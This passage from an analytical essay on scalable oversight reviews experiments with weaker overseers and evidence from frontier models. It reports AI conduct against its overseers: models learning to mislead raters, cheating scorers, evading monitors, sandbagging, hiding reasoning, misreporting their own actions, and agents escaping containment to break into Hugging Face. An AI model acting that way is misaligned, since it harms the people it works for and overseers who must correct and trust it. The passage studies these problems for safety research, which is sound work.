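After each of the bridge and aircraft disasters, engineers were still there to study the wreckage. This was true even after very large errors. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons but which yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers could still find and correct their mistake, which was assuming that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

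An AI that took over or killed everyone would leave nobody to do this. Carlsmith replies that people can still learn from lesser failures, and that developers might, for example, catch a model trying and failing to take over. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay describes the problem as one of control, in which people must correct a system faster than it goes off course. They also need a working way to make corrections. Yudkowsky's example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA could repair by radio until a 1982 update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna.

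The engineering record partly supports Carlsmith, because survivable warnings often preceded the disasters. Bridges had bounced before one fell, and O-rings had burned on flights that landed safely. But people may do little about such warnings, as when the ACI took 52 years to act on Kani's beam tests. Christiano worries about similar inaction in AI, because companies can sell useful products without solving alignment and may not be forced to solve it until it is too late.

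Unlike repairing a cracked girder, training a model against the misbehaviour that overseers catch may make the next fault harder to see, because it leaves untouched whatever they missed. Later models could then show fewer warning signs whether or not they had fewer faults.

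## Experiments with overseers weaker than the model

Researchers can't measure how often overseers misjudge a model's work if nobody can tell whether the work is correct. They therefore study oversight at reduced scale, using tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the overseer and limit its time, information or ability, then use the answers to count the mistakes it missed. As with Froude's model ships, the results carry over only if the small test matches the real case in the quantities that matter.

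### People with an unreliable assistant

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use the designs. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed one called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well the non-experts did.

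Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight means methods that let an overseer judge work it could not judge unaided. One group of people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

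| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, mostly by cross-examining it and asking for quotations they could check. They were also overconfident. When the group's pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

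The participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. Overseers of a very capable model would lack this advantage. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five. These two people had scored 84% and 89% unaided, so they were not weaker than the model. Dropping them was consistent with the design but left only eight people. Nobody had set up the assistant to mislead the participants.

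### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseer with a small model. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

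Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large model has already learned a lot from its general training, so the supervisor's labels may only have to indicate which task it should do.

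Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% across small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chat answer people prefer | About 10% | Roughly constant |

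Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer even when it differed from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, the team trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, used it to label examples for a still larger one, and so on. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the weak labels. The gradual method helped little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting chat preferences, which matters because developers use such predictors to train chat models.

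Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their tests differ from having people supervise a superhuman model. First, a future model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it may find human errors easy to imitate. The student models in their tests were not similarly familiar with the errors of small models. Second, the students' general training included text by people who could already do these tasks well. GPT-4's training data, for example, contained plenty of good human reasoning about ethics and common sense, but no one has written down superhuman reasoning for a future model to train on.

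Both differences probably make the published figures too optimistic. There is direct evidence about the first. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and in a further experiment students recovered more of the gap when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are easy to imitate, a stronger student might recover less of the gap.

### Debate with a judge who has not read the text

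In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

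| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | 89% or more |

When the team made the models more persuasive, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges of consultants became less accurate. Debate judges improved because persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. If that held generally, debate would work better as models improved.

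However, the judges could have understood the story and lacked only access to it. In some debates the judge was the same model as the debaters. Debaters could also quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not, so the judge always had some evidence that nobody could fake. A person judging a debate about an unfamiliar kind of engineering might have no such evidence.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges and a wider set of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, but they thought consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant was wrong half the time. A clear gain over judges who answered without help or source text would have been stronger evidence, but their results as a whole did not show one.

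The comparison with consultancy is still useful because most people use AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. In experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. An ordinary assistant isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time, so people may do better with it than the judges did, but they may also be less suspicious of it.

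### Training that lowers the catch rate

None of these studies trained a model for long against the judgement of the people who then assessed it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human ratings. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to assess the results. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

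Using people to score every answer during training would have cost too much, so the team used stand-ins. For the reading questions, these were models trained to predict human ratings of similar answers or of general chat. For programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This was close to the average of 2.4 simple tests that the programmers wrote themselves in a pilot study, and the stand-in agreed with people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

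| Task and stand-in | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, ratings of general chat | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the answers after training, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. After the first kind of training, readers choosing between two options were right less than half the time. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people tended to write.

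The questions and time limits were the same throughout, and the models had become no better at the task, so comparing their ability before and after training would not have revealed the change. The catch rate depends on how hard training has pushed towards approval as well as on how capable the model is, so developers can't safely rely on a single measurement of it. The toy model in the previous section treated the catch rate as fixed during training.

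The short time limits and stand-in scores restrict what we can conclude from the result. Careful reviewers with a day for each program would presumably have caught more. But developers also train on hurried ratings and on models that predict those ratings, so the set-up was fairly realistic for its time.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. It did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Relying on the first result would be the same kind of mistake as testing a specimen that differs from the product, and the second is a reason to doubt any detector tested only on faults its developers planted.

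### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few overseers or a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find how the result changes with the capability of each side. They had many models play four games in both roles, as the overseer and as the opponent trying to get past it, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. With G for the overseer's rating at the game and H for the opponent's,

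chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each game, they fitted a line showing how skill at the game rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate the overseer's chances of winning against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

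| Game | Overseer's job | Skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the hidden killer among them | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
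| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The much better figure for debate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. The figure for Wargames shows that a favourable trend isn't enough. Overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, but they must have started far behind.

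These percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, not counted from games won, so they depend on the lines staying straight. Engels and colleagues checked their method on a simpler counting game, where skill was flat among the weakest models, rose, then levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy. They assumed no such levelling off in the four estimates.

The sabotage game also shows that a slope can depend on a temporary limit. More capable models did better mainly because more of their sabotage worked, but they were no better than weaker models at hiding working sabotage. Once every model can write sabotage that works, they can't improve that way any further, and we can't tell from the results so far whether success will then depend on hiding it.

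### Whether the gap is the right variable

The four games give some evidence that success depends on more than the gap in capability between a model and its overseer. In the Elo formula, the same gap always gives the same chance of success only if both sides' skill rises equally fast with general ability, which did not happen in any of the four games.

With invented figures, let the overseer's skill be 600 plus half its general rating, and let the opponent's skill equal its general rating. The gap in general rating is 200 points in every row:

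| General rating, overseer and opponent | Skill, overseer and opponent | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 600 | 800 and 600 | 76% |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 1,100 and 1,200 | 36% |
| 1,600 and 1,800 | 1,400 and 1,800 | 9% |

A developer who kept the gap at 200 points would see oversight go from good to nearly useless. If the slopes were swapped, oversight would improve. Tests of weak models with weaker overseers are therefore not scale models of overseeing strong ones, even at the same gap, unless someone has measured both slopes and has reason to think they will last. In the terms of the earlier sections, the capability gap leaves out at least one dimensionless group.

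Engels and colleagues also asked whether overseers could cross a large gap in small steps, as Christiano proposes, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, that the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that the total gap is 800 points:

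| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 13% |

Small steps help a lot here, but only up to a point, because each additional step is another chance to fail. If the task gave the overseer no advantage, one step would be best and would work only 1% of the time. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so adding more would not improve them.

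The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a fault that one overseer misses could pass to the next model and make it a worse overseer. The opponents in these games were ordinary models instructed to cheat. Engels and colleagues suggest that testing against models trained to cheat would be more realistic.

### Automated research on weak-to-strong training

Later work on weak-to-strong training has partly replicated the first results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds a classifier that predicts whether the strong model can already answer a question, so that training can rely less on weak labels when it can. A classifier trained only on school science questions worked to some degree on other subjects and on maths problems of a different difficulty. This is encouraging, but the classifier's mistakes are another source of bad labels.

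The largest improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor and student were small open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was again to predict which chat answer people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

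If that result held generally, weak supervision would be nearly as good as correct answers. The follow-up tests were much less impressive:

| Where the team tried the agents' methods | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out chat preferences | 97% of the gap recovered by the best method |
| Maths and programming | One of two methods worked on both, the other only on maths |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system | A gain of 0.5 points, within the noise |

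The team tried only one method on the larger model and suspects that it asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way, so a better version might work. Still, the failure to transfer fits the team's general impression that the agents' methods exploit features of the particular data and models on which the agents found them.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many versions of a model with different random settings and kept the one that scored best by chance. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. For programming problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, so they did not need the weak supervisor. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They could recognise the tricks because the experiment had correct answers and a score meant to measure something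 specific, neither of which people have when they supervise work they can't judge.

### Repairing the behaviour of stronger models

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical job. They looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The study's measure, which resembles the gap recovered, is the share that training closes of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, averaged so that a failure to improve on any one benchmark gives zero overall.

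The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal) of this distance. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven behaviours, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

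Most of this work has a strong model improving weaker ones, the reverse of the problem in this section. In one experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap on automated behavioural audits. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

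That is the most direct evidence so far that a slightly weaker model can help align a stronger one, and the training used only about 2,400 examples. But the capability gap was tiny. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The audits covered the ten behaviours the agent was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

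The weaker model also did not have to judge whether the stronger one's behaviour was good, because the audits did that. The experiment therefore tests whether a weaker model can search for a remedy when a reliable measure exists. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, where a flawed judgement could let a bad remedy through. Even though the measures were good, a monitor caught the agent cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The count excludes any cheating that the monitor missed.

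### What would have to stay constant

A trend on one task is weak evidence about another. As student models got larger, they recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess. Someone who had tested only language would have expected larger models to do better on chess too. Results for an overseer who is weak for one reason are likewise weak evidence about an overseer who is weak for another. A judge who hasn't read a story can follow any argument about it, and a hurried reviewer can be given more time, but neither arguments nor time will help someone who cannot understand the work.

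There is some evidence that larger and smaller models make similar kinds of mistakes. *CritICL* (2026) compared two models from the same family, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their most common types of failure came in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean the same order), and seven of the ten most common were the same. Results on small models may therefore be a fair guide to which ordinary errors an overseer should look for in a larger model from the same family, but they don't show whether the larger model will start hiding its errors, because those failure counts would not include such concealment.

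Researchers in these experiments have the correct answers, a condition that is harder to preserve in real use. Burns and colleagues found that strong students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' errors. Stopping at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. A developer training a model on work that nobody can check would not know when to stop or which of several methods had worked.

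None of these trends is good enough to predict how oversight would work on a model far more capable than its overseers. The slopes differ between tasks, some have causes that are likely to disappear, and the one large success shrank to almost nothing on a production model. The evidence for comparisons between methods is stronger. Debate did better than a lone consultant in several experiments, and it is reasonable to prefer it where a judge would otherwise hear only one side.

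The case for extrapolating would be stronger if researchers made forecasts and checked them, as the trials of HMS *Greyhound* checked Froude's. They could fit a trend on small models, predict the overseers' error rate for the next size up, and measure it. Burns and colleagues did part of this by holding out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods. A series of correct forecasts would justify relying on the trend for one more step on similar tasks. These forecasts would still cover only tasks with known answers, so developers would need a separate reason to expect the same trend on work that nobody can grade.

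## Evidence from frontier models in testing and use

Researchers can count the mistakes an overseer missed when they already know the right answers, but developers usually don't have those answers for the work their newest models do. They have to look for indirect signs that a method validated on earlier models has weakened, then ask whether the models' capability relative to their overseers is the reason. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published several accounts of its own failures in the second half of 2026.

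### Recognised tests and longer tasks

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

At that level, the effect on test results could be small. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. As recognition rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls only from 9.8% to 7.9%. If recognition reached 90%, the measured rate would be 1% and the test would be close to useless. A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. Still, the rise in recognition is a change in the wrong direction, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls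 For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects it to continue.

Tests can also miss a failure because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

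This is unsurprising, because even a small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step, the chance of at least one such action is 2% in a task of 20 steps and 86% in a task of 2,000. Task length was the variable that went beyond its tested range. People recognised the failures once they saw them, so the model's capability relative to its overseers does not explain why the tests missed them. OpenAI's remedy was ordinary engineering. It built new evaluations from the observed failures and found that models that improved on them behaved more safely in real use.

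### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and warned that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

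The most worrying results came from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. These tests show what the model can do when told to, so they don't establish how it tends to behave. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard tests of how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour.

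OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is good news only if the monitors still catch a similar share. Suppose, with invented figures, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags:

| Share of Astra's misbehaviour caught | Times Astra really misbehaved |
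|---|---|
| 80% | 50 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 20% | 200 |

The true catch rate may have fallen very little, since a monitor can also see a model's actions. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. But a count of flags alone cannot show an improvement when the reasoning has become less informative.

Astra's design changed along with its capability, so the decline may not be due to capability alone. Astra uses a looped architecture, which repeats some of the internal processing before the model writes anything. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning, but the experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, not necessarily because it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

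Capability and architecture changed together, as temperature and leak-check pressure did in the shuttle flights, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects. OpenAI could learn more by training a looped and an unlooped model to the same level of capability and comparing their reasoning.

Even if capability is the cause, this is a different problem from an overseer who can't follow a difficult argument, because a more intelligent reader would not help much if the incriminating step is missing from the written reasoning. The developers had some warning of this, since Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the review of written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

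### Measures and reviewers at their limits

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. No alignment technique failed here, but above that limit developers have lost one way of telling how far a new model is beyond the last one. METR does at least state its tested range, while the engineers who used the 1963 shear rule on thick slabs had no such range printed beside the formula.

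Mathematics shows how overseers can keep up with work that is beyond most of them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. Mathematicians would need a long time to review them all, but some of the results come with proofs in Lean, a formal language, so a proof checker can do most of the reviewing. For those results, relative capability may be quite favourable to overseers even if no person could have found the proof. Most work that developers need to check, such as a plan for training the next model safely, has no equivalent of Lean.

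A persuasive model is a greater risk where people have to rely on their own judgement. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. A model can persuade without deceiving, and in controlled debates persuasiveness helped judges when both sides were persuasive. But it makes any technique that depends on one person's impression of one model's answer less reliable.

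### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, comes close to naming relative capability as a regime variable. It states that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it proposes limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models.

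OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for it as a common measure across companies. The Free Press Journal lists the levels at which new abilities appeared in OpenAI's models. The last column assumes the figures are natural logarithms per token and converts them into the typical probability a model gives the correct next token.

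| Log-perplexity | Ability | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful written reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | About 50% |

The measure changes smoothly, but a small improvement in it may greatly change what a model can do. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear where they did. He expects more of them in the next range, and The Free Press Journal reports that he admitted OpenAI may not be testing for them. Anyone setting a limit must therefore do so without knowing which mechanism will govern beyond it.

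Perplexity is also an incomplete regime variable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. More fundamentally, perplexity describes only the model. OpenAI wants to limit capability relative to people, so it would also need to measure what people and their tools can check.

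### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models, running as agents, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

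The dates in the technical report by OpenAI help to separate the faults:

| Date | Event | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and instances of forbidden internet access | Communication: in July the leaders of incident response still did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop | Judgement |
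| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing | Judgement |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a flaw nobody had known about | Containment |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring: OpenAI noticed only on 19 July |

The errors of judgement resemble those before *Challenger* more than those of an overseer who finds the work too difficult to assess. The staff who answered the June alert worked out roughly what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was, as Marshall's managers did with the burnt O-rings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

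Relative capability does help explain the failure of containment. OpenAI had designed its controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents then found a weakness that its engineers had missed. The barrier had held weaker models, but these agents were outside its tested range. However, the failure reflects the agents' ability relative to the people who built the barrier, and is little evidence of whether people could judge the agents' answers.

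Another possible explanation is training rather than capability. OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when unauthorised messages and internet access were possible, so the model may have learned to look for them. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to talk of lost human control and blamed faulty reward functions and the known limits of isolated test environments. The evidence about what the agents were trying to do supports her. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped write its postmortem thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But rewards are one of the main tools of alignment, so a faulty reward that nobody noticed is also an alignment failure.

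OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This suggests that the agents' activity was detectable, but that OpenAI mostly had not been monitoring for it. The replay favored the system, because its designers already knew what had happened.

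A second escape in September gives better evidence. A model in training reached the internet because of a configuration fault. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. So the monitoring worked on a new case, though containment had failed again.

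OpenAI has also changed its response rules since June, when staff saw no reason to stop the evaluation. It now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

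However, incident reports are a biased sample because break-ins, which leave logs and victims who complain, are more likely to be reported than subtly wrong answers that an overseer approves.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

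Overseers could still find these problems by testing OpenAI's most recent model, and the company acted on what they found. Finding them did not require judgement beyond human ability, because a record of the model's actions is enough to show whether it described them truthfully.

The alignment training did less well, because an improvement in one model did not carry over to the next. This is a reason not to assume that a technique will keep working after each upgrade. It is not evidence that relative capability was the cause, because a change in the training could have the same effect at constant capability. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training, which may show whether the later stages caused the problem.

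Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. Mowshowitz approved of it but expects such failures to keep happening.

### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries.

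The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* outlines the guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and not the model's later use. Developers would review the training data, penalise models that exploit loopholes, and block progress if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the graders. Developers would also attack their own containment to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor each run as it happens.

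Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This arrangement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as Thiokol's normal procedure did before the night of the *Challenger* teleconference. But it leaves the veto with people inside the company, and Robert Lund's reversal that night shows that such a power may do little under pressure. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff.

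OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was nevertheless using safety cases and had stopped relying on isolated environments alone.

Critics think the proposal is useful but too weak. Mowshowitz worries that it works through a list of known risks, and doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, objects that OpenAI treats the training as a necessity and only tries to minimise incidents, when it should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with other organisations.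 David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants laboratories to have the redundant protections of nuclear plants and busy airports.

Before a training run begins, developers have to extrapolate from earlier models to argue that the new model will be aligned. Containment is easier to argue for in advance because they can test it with their strongest existing models, though the new model may be better at attacking it.

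Outside checks have begun on a small scale. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These are good questions because the other evidence depends on assumptions about their answers.

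The access is limited, however. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's first assessment covers a single large training run and is narrower than METR had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants and falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.
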